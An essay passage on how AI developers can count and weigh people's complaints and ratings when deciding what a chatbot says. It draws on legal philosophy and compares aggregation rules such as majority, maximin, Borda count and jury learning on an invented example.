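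A company may be tempted to claim both roles anyway. If it picks raters who agree with it and then presents the result as the public's choice, blame for a harmful answer seems to pass to the raters while the company keeps control. Extension at least keeps responsibility with the company too. Under extension, a rater's sanction has no claim beyond the owner's. Coyne thinks the owner's claim is enough to decide whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, since the company has property rights and a reputation to protect. But Coyne prefers binding input from the public on whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

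### Wishes about other people's lives

Some sanctions may deserve less weight even when they are sincere. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, imagine Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the second wish isn't morally more important for being stronger, because it concerns what Ms B reads.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this a general rule. A *personal* preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an *external* preference is about how others should fare. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black people. The applicant might favour the policy because it improves their own chances, or out of contempt for Black people. Dworkin would leave the contempt out of the calculation.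 Applied to a chatbot, the rule would count "I don't want to hear this joke" and exclude "nobody should hear this joke". Parents Television Council members who complained about programmes they had not watched were mostly expressing external preferences.

Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting, because it ignores something people really want. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument. Chang prefers to argue that adding up preferences is appealing because it treats everyone as an equal, so a preference that denies others equal concern has no claim to be counted.

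Chang also explains why it isn't enough to give such preferences a low weight: however low the weight, a large enough majority can still prevail. If hostility to a minority counts for one hundredth as much as an ordinary interest, the interests of a minority of 1,000 outweigh the hostility of 50,000 equally intense opponents, but not of 200,000.

The rule has a serious drawback, because Dworkin also classed moral convictions and affection for others as external. The father near Jacksonville who complained about swearing in his children's cartoons was thinking of his children, so under a strict reading his complaint would have no weight as a preference. Chang softens the rule by counting moral views when they affect a person's own life. Someone who objects to pornography on moral grounds can ask not to encounter it in the street, but can't ask that others not look at it at home.

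The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. But he still counted people's concern for family and friends. (Chang notes that he later accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion.) Harsanyi added that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". This suggests that a platform should ignore a malicious report but not ban the person who made it.

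Harsanyi also replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. Under this rule, a demand to ban a film because two young murderers had supposedly watched it would lose its weight. The rule also gives considerable power to whoever decides what better-informed people would want.

A flag or a thumbs-down doesn't reveal its motive, so a platform can rarely apply either filter directly. Motive also matters less than it first seems, because a bad motive is a reason to give less weight to what the person wants, but their sanction may still be accurate evidence. If the person who reported several hundred drag performers had also reported one real scammer, spite would have been no reason to leave the scammer's account up.

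Dworkin recognised that votes have the same problem, because they mix personal and external preferences that nobody can separate. He proposed protecting certain liberties from majorities in advance, especially speech and sexual relations, where external preferences are likely to decide the outcome. A developer could do something similar, without having to guess anyone's motives, by deciding that a chatbot will describe a gay couple as readily as a straight one, however many people click thumbs-down.

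### Offence and the sensitive audience

In *Offense to Others* (1985), Joel Feinberg sets out how much offence should count in deciding whether to ban something by law. Offence counts for more when it is intense, lasting, widely shared and hard to avoid. It counts for little if only abnormally sensitive people feel it, or if the people offended knowingly risked it. Feinberg then weighs the offence against the value of the conduct to the person doing it and to everyone else.

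By these tests, ten people in a thousand have a weak case against a joke they asked for, and a stronger one if the chatbot told it unprompted after they mentioned a bereavement. The test of how widely people share the offence works badly for insults aimed at a minority. If the joke mocks a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, we may expect only 1 per cent to object, and their sensitivity is not abnormal. Feinberg was also writing about criminal law, and a company that stops telling a joke needs less justification than a state that sends someone to prison.

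Courts have repeatedly changed how sensitive a reader they imagine when judging obscenity. In *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), an English court considered an anti-Catholic pamphlet about what priests asked women in confession. Its test was whether the text tended to "deprave and corrupt" people who might get hold of it and "whose minds are open to such immoral influences." American courts adopted the test and often applied it to single passages, so in effect the most susceptible readers limited what everyone could buy.

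The US Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Courts now had to ask how the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would see the dominant theme of the whole work. The FCC's "average viewer" is a similar figure. Courts could still convict under the new test, and Samuel Roth, the bookseller in the case, lost and went to prison.

If 1 per cent of readers are highly susceptible, they come close to having a veto under the Hicklin test and have almost no influence under Roth. Neither test is right for every purpose. If an answer might push a suicidal user towards self-harm, it hardly matters that the average user would find it harmless. The Hicklin test makes more sense for serious harm to vulnerable people than for offence, provided there is evidence that the harm occurs.

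The Court later limited the community's role. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), it held that whether a work has serious literary or scientific value depends on whether a reasonable person would find such value in it, not on how many people in a given community accept the work. American obscenity law thus roughly follows the constitutive view for offensiveness and the evidential view for value.

### Hart and Devlin on disgust

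An average person can still be prejudiced. In 1957 a British committee led by John Wolfenden recommended legalising sex between consenting men in private. The judge Patrick Devlin objected in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds society together, so the law may protect it. He looked for that morality in the ordinary reasonable person, the sort who might sit on a jury. Before the law could act, the conduct had to arouse real "intolerance, indignation and disgust" in such people, not just a majority's dislike.

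Hart answered most fully in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He saw no evidence that tolerating private homosexuality made societies fall apart. He also refused to count the distress people feel merely from knowing what others do in private. He argued that punishing people for causing that distress would be punishing them simply because others object to what they do.

Hart and Devlin disagreed about whether strong and widespread disgust is a reason to forbid something, and they could have disagreed about this even if they had accepted the same opinion polls. Parliament legalised sex in private between two men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and Devlin's prediction of social collapse looks poor in hindsight.

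Dworkin criticised Devlin on different grounds. He accepted that a community's morality counts, but denied that disgust alone amounts to a morality. He argued that a moral position needs reasons, and that prejudice, mere emotion, false beliefs about the facts and opinions merely copied from others don't qualify. The form letters about *Without a Trace* may fail this test because their senders may have copied their opinions from others.

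### People who are affected, informed or stuck with the result

Another reason to give a sanction more weight is that the sanctioner is affected by the behaviour. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position often know things about it that outsiders miss, including how a decision will harm them. This is a reason to use a diverse panel, which may differ from a representative one. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random panel of 100 people will include nobody from it about 37 per cent of the time. A company that wants to know how a joke affects that group has to recruit its members deliberately.

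Usually, however, people on both sides are affected, and some are better organised than others. In 1937 Congress heard from birdseed makers but not from marijuana smokers, who had far more to lose. So being affected is a reason to count the effect on each person, whether or not they complain, but it doesn't give those who complain the right to decide.

Someone's knowledge of the context is a reason to trust them about what words mean. Drag performers, for example, can tell a friendly insult from a hostile one. The police who objected to drill music said they understood its slang too, but someone can understand a lyric and still be wrong about whether removing it will save lives.

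People who have to live with the outcome have a different kind of claim. A rater who never uses the chatbot loses nothing by judging carelessly, but its users may live with the results for years. Users therefore have a reason to judge carefully and, on the authority view, some right to a say. Coyne notes that people accept majority rule more easily when they vote on many issues and win some of them. A group that always loses has to live with other people's decisions, which is a reason to give it some protection beyond its votes.

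### Reformers as a loud minority

Reformers usually start as a small group that complains a great deal, and nearly all the arguments so far count against such groups. Nobody can change a norm alone, so the first people to challenge one are bound to seem to be behaving inappropriately. A system that counts their complaints only after broad agreement will tend to preserve whatever people already approve of. For example, a chatbot trained on the public's sanctions in 1820 would probably have criticized women for demanding the vote.

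A useful test of each criterion is whether it would have excluded the founders of two successful campaigns. In 1980 Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in California after a drunk driver with earlier convictions killed her thirteen-year-old daughter. In 1971 Clara Gouin started a group in Maryland to oppose smoking around non-smokers, when more than a third of American adults smoked.

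| Criterion | Drink-driving campaign | Campaign against public smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for broad agreement | Perhaps not, since many people probably disapproved already | Probably, at first |
| Ignore external preferences | Yes, when campaigners spoke for strangers | No, when they breathed the smoke themselves |
| Ignore malice and resentment | No, unless someone mistook grief for malice | No |
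| Feinberg's tests | Hardly relevant, since the complaint was about deaths | Irritation alone was a modest case, though smoke at work was hard to avoid |
| Favour people who are affected | No, it would have helped them | No, though smokers were affected too |
| Ask for reasons | No | Only in part at first, and much less after 1981 |

The second row is the most troubling. No law could bring back Lightner's daughter, so much of what Lightner wanted was for other people's children to live. That preference is external, so Dworkin's rule would give it no weight. It would be strange to count the preferences of drivers who enjoyed a drink but not those of a mother trying to prevent more deaths.

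Her complaint can still matter under the rule, because she was also pointing out that people were dying. The victims had a personal interest in staying alive, which counts no matter who draws attention to it. John Stuart Mill's principle, which Chang quotes, allows society to restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others, and drink-driving easily qualifies. So even if a campaigner's wish carries no weight of its own, the facts behind it can decide the matter. This is especially important for small children and others who can't complain for themselves.

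Smoking shows that a criterion can work at one time and fail at another. In 1971 there was little direct evidence that other people's smoke caused serious disease, and many complaints were about stinging eyes and smelly clothes. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that other people's smoke causes disease in healthy non-smokers. Anyone who demanded strict proof would have spent a decade dismissing campaigners who turned out to be right. By then, people had also begun to change the norm. Leibo and colleagues cite public smoking as a case where informal sanctions helped a behaviour quickly become unacceptable.

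The reformer objection must also account for other loud minorities. Harry Anslinger and the Parents Television Council would have called themselves reformers, as did the campaigners who won a national ban on alcohol in 1919, which Americans repealed in 1933. If being a loud minority were a reason to win, all of them would have deserved to win. Even a good reformer may ask for too much. Lightner's organisation helped to raise the drinking age to 21 across the country, which also restricted 19-year-olds who never drove. Her daughter's death was a powerful reason to stop drunk driving but a weaker reason to raise the drinking age.

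### Reasons and volume

The volume of sanctions, measured properly, indicates how many people object and perhaps how strongly, while the reasons people give indicate what they object to, which others can then check. If a thousand people send the same argument, that shows a thousand people care, but it doesn't make the argument a thousand times better, and one person with a new argument may have found something the others missed.

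A sanction should not always need a reason to count. Leibo and colleagues describe implicit norms, which people follow and enforce without being able to state them. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's interviews, people condemned eating one's dead pet dog and kept condemning it after they ran out of arguments. Few people could explain why a particular distance from a stranger is right, but a robot that ignored it would be unpleasant to meet. Requiring reasons would also favour articulate people with time to write.

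A better rule might let a sanction qualify in either of two ways. An objection would count without an explanation if a proper sample showed that it was widespread, unless its aim was to deny some people equal treatment. An objection from only a few people would qualify for investigation, though not automatic acceptance, if it gave a reason that others could check. In 1971, Gouin's group could have asked for a study of non-smokers' health and for separate seating until the results came in, since separate seating was only a small burden on smokers.

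Someone still has to judge the reasons, and Leibo and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that standards of good reasoning are norms that communities uphold through sanctions. If they are right, judging by reasons still relies partly on sanctions. But people who disagree about smoking can share a standard for counting cases of lung cancer. Where they share no such standard, as in much of the dispute over bias in chatbots, the outcome will depend less on reasons and more on who has the authority to decide.

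## Counting rules compared on one example

A company with the authority to decide what its chatbot says still needs a way to turn people's approval and disapproval into a verdict. Different counting rules can give opposite verdicts on the same opinions, as an invented population of 1,000 people shows. In it, 900 people belong to group A and 100 to a minority, group B. The company has to decide whether its chatbot may produce three things:

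- A bawdy comic sketch in the style of B's own humour, which 300 members of A and 10 of B dislike.
- A joke that uses a slur for B, which 270 members of A and 80 of B dislike.
- Criticism of B's leaders, which 90 members of A and 80 of B dislike.

In each case, everyone else is happy for the chatbot to go ahead.

### Counting the complaints about the sketch

In total, 310 people (31 per cent) dislike the sketch, but the company sees only the feedback they send. Suppose one in ten of the people who dislike it respond, and one in thirty of those who like it. That gives 31 objectors and 23 approvers. Five of the objectors file 40 complaints each and the other 26 file one each, so the log contains 226 complaints and 23 approvals.

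| What the company counts | Against | Total | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 226 | 249 | 91% |
| Each respondent once | 31 | 54 | 57% |
| Each respondent, corrected for response rates | 310 | 1,000 | 31% |

Removing the duplicates still leaves a majority against the sketch, because objectors were three times as likely as approvers to respond. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each objector as ten people and each approver as thirty. It works perfectly here only because the example is invented and its response rates are known. Only about four of the 54 respondents would come from B, too few to show what B thinks of a sketch in its own style.

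### Five rules

From here on, assume that the company knows everyone's opinion. It could apply any of these rules:

- Majority of all: bar an output if more than half of the whole population objects.
- Equal group weights: average the percentages of A and B who object, and bar the output if the average is above 50.
- Affected group alone: bar it if more than half of B objects.
- Bridging: bar it only if more than half of each group objects.
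- Maximin: see how many members of the less satisfied group would be happy if the output were allowed, and how many if it were barred. Pick the choice with the higher percentage.

| Rule | Sketch | Slur joke | Criticism of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all | Allowed (31% object) | Allowed (35%) | Allowed (17%) |
| Equal group weights | Allowed (22%) | Barred (55%) | Allowed (45%) |
| Affected group alone | Allowed (10%) | Barred (80%) | Barred (80%) |
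| Bridging | Allowed (33% of A, 10% of B) | Allowed (30% of A, 80% of B) | Allowed (10% of A, 80% of B) |
| Maximin | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |

All five rules allow the sketch, so for that output the choice of rule doesn't matter. Only the faulty count would have barred it.

Majority rule allows the slur joke because B is too small to affect the result. Even if all 100 members of B objected, the total would reach only 37 per cent.

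Bridging allows the slur joke because most of A doesn't mind it, but that result depends on how the rule handles disagreement between the groups. If the chatbot could say only what a majority of each group approved of, which is closer to how Community Notes decides whether to show a note, bridging would bar both the joke and the criticism.

Maximin bars the slur joke, because allowing it would satisfy only 20 per cent of B, while barring it satisfies 30 per cent of A. It allows the criticism, because allowing it also satisfies 20 per cent of B, while barring it would satisfy only 10 per cent of A. With two groups, maximin always gives the same result as equal group weights, because both bar an output exactly when the two percentages of objectors add up to more than 100. With three groups, the results can differ. If 5, 70 and 90 per cent object, the average is 55, so equal weights bar the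 output. Maximin allows it, because barring it would satisfy only 5 per cent of one group, while allowing it satisfies at least 10 per cent of every group.

The slur joke and the criticism upset the same share of B. Equal weights and maximin treat them differently only because more of A dislikes the joke. If 270 members of A, rather than 90, had disliked the criticism, both rules would have barred it too. But the main reason to treat them differently is that a slur demeans people for belonging to B, while the criticism is about what B's leaders do with their power, and some members of B may badly need to hear it. The percentages don't show this, so a company that wants to protect criticism of powerful people has to say so before counting the responses.

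### Choosing the seats on a jury

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has long compared rules like these. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should use this theory when people's feedback conflicts.

Three of the five rules differ only in how much weight they give B: 10 per cent under majority rule, 50 under equal weights and 100 when B decides alone. With a method that Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Jury Learning*, a developer can choose any weight in between. It works as follows:

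1. The developer trains a model to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would label a new comment.
2. The developer allots seats on a jury, for instance six to A and six to B.
3. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen raters from each group, predicts their labels and averages them. It does this for many juries and reports the median.

On a jury with six seats for each group, an average of 6.6 of the 12 jurors would object to the slur joke. A majority of a single jury would object only about 53 per cent of the time, which is why the system draws many juries.

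The system can also find the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. In the example, B needs at least five of the twelve seats for the average jury to bar the slur joke, and at least seven to bar the criticism. No allocation would bar the sketch. Presenting a dispute about weights this way is useful because people can argue about whether B should have five seats without first agreeing on a theory of fairness.

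Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the raters behind a large toxicity dataset and changed 14 per cent of the classifications. Their model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier, but a predicted juror still can't explain a vote or correct a wrong prediction.

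The jury's make-up can also vary with the subject, for example by adding religious raters when a comment is about religion. That would help with the slur joke, but it could also give B enough seats to suppress criticism of its leaders.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds maximin into feedback training. It groups raters by their choices, without using demographic data. The method assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best explains that rater's choices, retrains each model on its new group, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot in small steps, each time improving the chatbot's score with whichever group is currently worst off.

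When the researchers trained a single reward model on two equally large groups with different tastes, it predicted one group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. By the minority's standards, a chatbot trained on the unbalanced data beat the original model 45 per cent of the time. With maximin, this rose to 60 per cent, and the majority's figure rose from 55 to 57.5 per cent.

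This result is encouraging but limited. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the answers, and there were only 50 test prompts, so chance could easily move these figures by seven points. The groups' wishes may also have been easier to reconcile than those of A and B. In a smaller experiment, for example, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The chatbot can't satisfy both A and B, because it either tells the slur joke or doesn't.

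Maximin also depends heavily on who counts as a group, so redrawing the groups can give a few people much more power even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the 50 most loyal followers of B's leaders, all of whom object to the criticism, become a group of their own. Allowing the criticism would satisfy nobody in that group, while barring it would satisfy 10 per cent of A, so maximin bars it. Equal group weights would bar it too.

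### The rule inside ordinary feedback training

A developer who trains a reward model on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula uses a counting rule without having to choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who made each choice, the model's scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer.

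*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. When the formula fits the data as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's score.

Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the chatbot can tell the slur joke, tell a clean joke or refuse. The 650 people who like the slur joke rank it first, the clean joke second and a refusal last. The other 350 rank the clean joke first, a refusal second and the slur joke last.

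| Answer | Preferred to slur joke | Preferred to clean joke | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur joke | – | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Clean joke | 35% | – | 100% | 67.5% |
| Refusal | 35% | 0% | – | 17.5% |

Under Borda count, the clean joke scores highest, even though 65 per cent of people prefer the slur joke to it. The method tends to favour compromises that most people can accept. Critics say this rewards blandness, but in this example it means B is not insulted.

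The clean joke would lose its lead if developers replaced each split vote with the majority's choice before training, as some do. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. The slur joke wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

Near-copies can also change the result. If the data include a slightly reworded copy of the slur joke, the original's average falls to 60 per cent, but the clean joke's falls further, to 57. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If the two versions of the slur joke share one answer's weight, the clean joke leads again. But someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

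The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, which can cause other errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The slur joke may raise the same problem. Suppose everyone who likes it gains one unit of enjoyment and each objector in A loses one. The joke then does more harm than good if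 each objector in B loses more than 4.75 units, but the comparisons would be the same whether they lose one unit or twenty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. A developer can then prefer answers that do acceptably even at the low end of their range, which would count against the slur joke. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the best cautious version.

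Halpern and colleagues also describe Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Under a standard model of how raters choose, its worst-case guarantee of total satisfaction is nearly the best that any method can achieve from anonymous comparisons. In this example, though, a model trained this way would tell the slur joke every time, because that joke beats both alternatives.

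### Raters who misreport their preferences

Borda count gives people a reason to lie. If 51 fans of the slur joke pretend to prefer a refusal to the clean joke, the clean joke's average falls just below 65 per cent and the slur joke wins. The slur joke's opponents can't respond in the same way, because they already rank it last.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how much damage one such rater can do. In their model, the developer uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater cares about various features of an answer. A single dissenter can exaggerate a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about and, in the worst case, make the trained model almost as bad for the group as possible. The researchers proved this for a method that maximises average satisfaction, and also showed that raters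 can gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF.

The researchers prove that with k raters, a method that completely removes the incentive to lie may deliver only 1/k of the possible satisfaction. Their proof draws on a classic theorem about voting, which says that such a method must either follow one person or choose between two options fixed in advance. With 40 raters, following one person could mean ignoring the other 39. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

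As a compromise, they propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature. If five raters value bluntness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last rater claims to value it at 50, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method keeps the gain from lying small only under certain assumptions, including that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. The median also discounts sincere strong feelings as much as exaggerated ones. In the example, the median person likes the slur joke, so the median favors it however much it hurts B.

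Rules that give groups special weight also give people a reason to lie about which group they belong to. If B decides alone and 61 of the joke's fans in A claim to be members of B, only 80 of the 161 apparent members object. That is fewer than half, so the chatbot may tell the joke.

### Several acceptable answers

Some of the conflict comes from insisting on one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable, and let them accept any number. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so both answers make sense. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79 per cent), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two judges, and picking a single winner would have discarded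 all but one of these answers.

That percentage is weaker evidence about culture than it seems, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. But the study shows that asking people to pick a favourite hides how much else they would accept. If everyone in the invented population finds the clean joke acceptable, asking about acceptability would show 100 per cent support for it and 65 per cent for the slur joke. A company could then choose the clean joke without claiming that most people like it best.

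A more radical answer is to train for each user separately. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a single reward serves an "average user" who may not exist. Gârbacea would let models adapt to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone, and claims this would help people with minority tastes without making things worse for the majority.

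The case for personalisation is convincing for technical detail or formality. It also works for the sketch, if the people who dislike the sketch only want to avoid seeing it themselves. It is weaker for the criticism of B's leaders. The 80 members of B who dislike that criticism would stop seeing it, and might never learn that their leaders had done something wrong. Gârbacea acknowledges the danger of such filter bubbles and of psychological manipulation, and proposes limits on personalisation. Somebody has to set those limits for everyone, which again requires a counting rule. Personalisation also can't settle what a chatbot should say to a mixed audience.

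### Models trained by communities

Leibo and colleagues propose an intermediate solution in their 2024 paper. One company would provide a base model with basic safety and legal safeguards, and communities and app developers would train their own versions of it. The sanctions that count would then be those of the model's users, and anyone who disliked a community's version could move to another.

In the example, a single chatbot that allows the criticism leaves 170 people dissatisfied. If A and B each follow their own majority, A's chatbot allows it and B's does not, which leaves only 110 people dissatisfied (90 in A and 20 in B). For the slur joke, using separate chatbots reduces the number dissatisfied from 350 under majority rule to 290.

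The 20 dissatisfied members of B, however, are now worse off, because they wanted to hear criticism of their leaders and their community's chatbot won't provide it. Leibo and colleagues concede that leaving may be too hard for someone whose friends are in the community. They also warn that members may let others do the training, since everyone benefits from a well-trained model whether or not they helped. If so, the most persistent members would end up training it, and a community of 100 could have the same trouble with loud minorities as a company with millions of users.

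A's chatbot tells jokes that use a slur for B. Members of B don't have to use the chatbot, but they have to live among people who do. Leibo and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an extremist network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The provider of the base model could forbid this, but it would then be deciding which communities' norms are acceptable. Leibo and colleagues offer no general answer, though they suggest involving the public in drawing up a policy. They consider tolerating a whole subgroup that the larger group finds unacceptable a much harder problem than tolerating one odd individual, and think personalisation doesn't address it.

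Community models therefore make most sense where a community's norms mainly affect its own members and those members can easily leave, as with a forum for comedy writers. These models are a poor substitute for shared rules about how groups treat one another.

### A procedure for counting sanctions

No rule in the example is best for every output, but a company can still avoid the worst errors and make its choices open to challenge. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

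1. Remove duplicates. The company counts each person once for each output, however many reports they file. It keeps the text of the extra reports in case one of them contains a new reason.
2. Correct for silence. The company asks a random sample that includes people who have never given feedback. It also samples B separately, because 200 people drawn at random from the example would include only about 20 members of B.
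3. State the role of the sanctioner. People may be applying the company's standard, giving evidence or making the decision. Coyne notes that giving a minority group extra weight may make sense when its members give evidence or decide, but probably not when they merely apply the company's standard. Members of B are the best witnesses to how the slur affects them, but that doesn't entitle them to a veto over criticism of their leaders.
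4. Choose a rule and publish it before counting. The company should also say in advance which groups it recognises, what happens when they disagree and which subjects are exempt. Otherwise, it could get either verdict on the slur joke by choosing the rule afterwards. For this population, equal group weights would be a defensible choice, with an exemption for criticism of people in power. The chatbot would then perform the sketch, refuse to tell the slur joke and criticise B's leaders even if A came to admire them.
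5. Allow appeal. Anyone affected should be able to challenge a verdict by giving a reason, and someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should review it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a new norm but wait to apply it until it has passed safety tests, and the same delay would give people time to object. If an appeal succeeds, the company has to correct the training data and retrain the model as well as restore the one answer.
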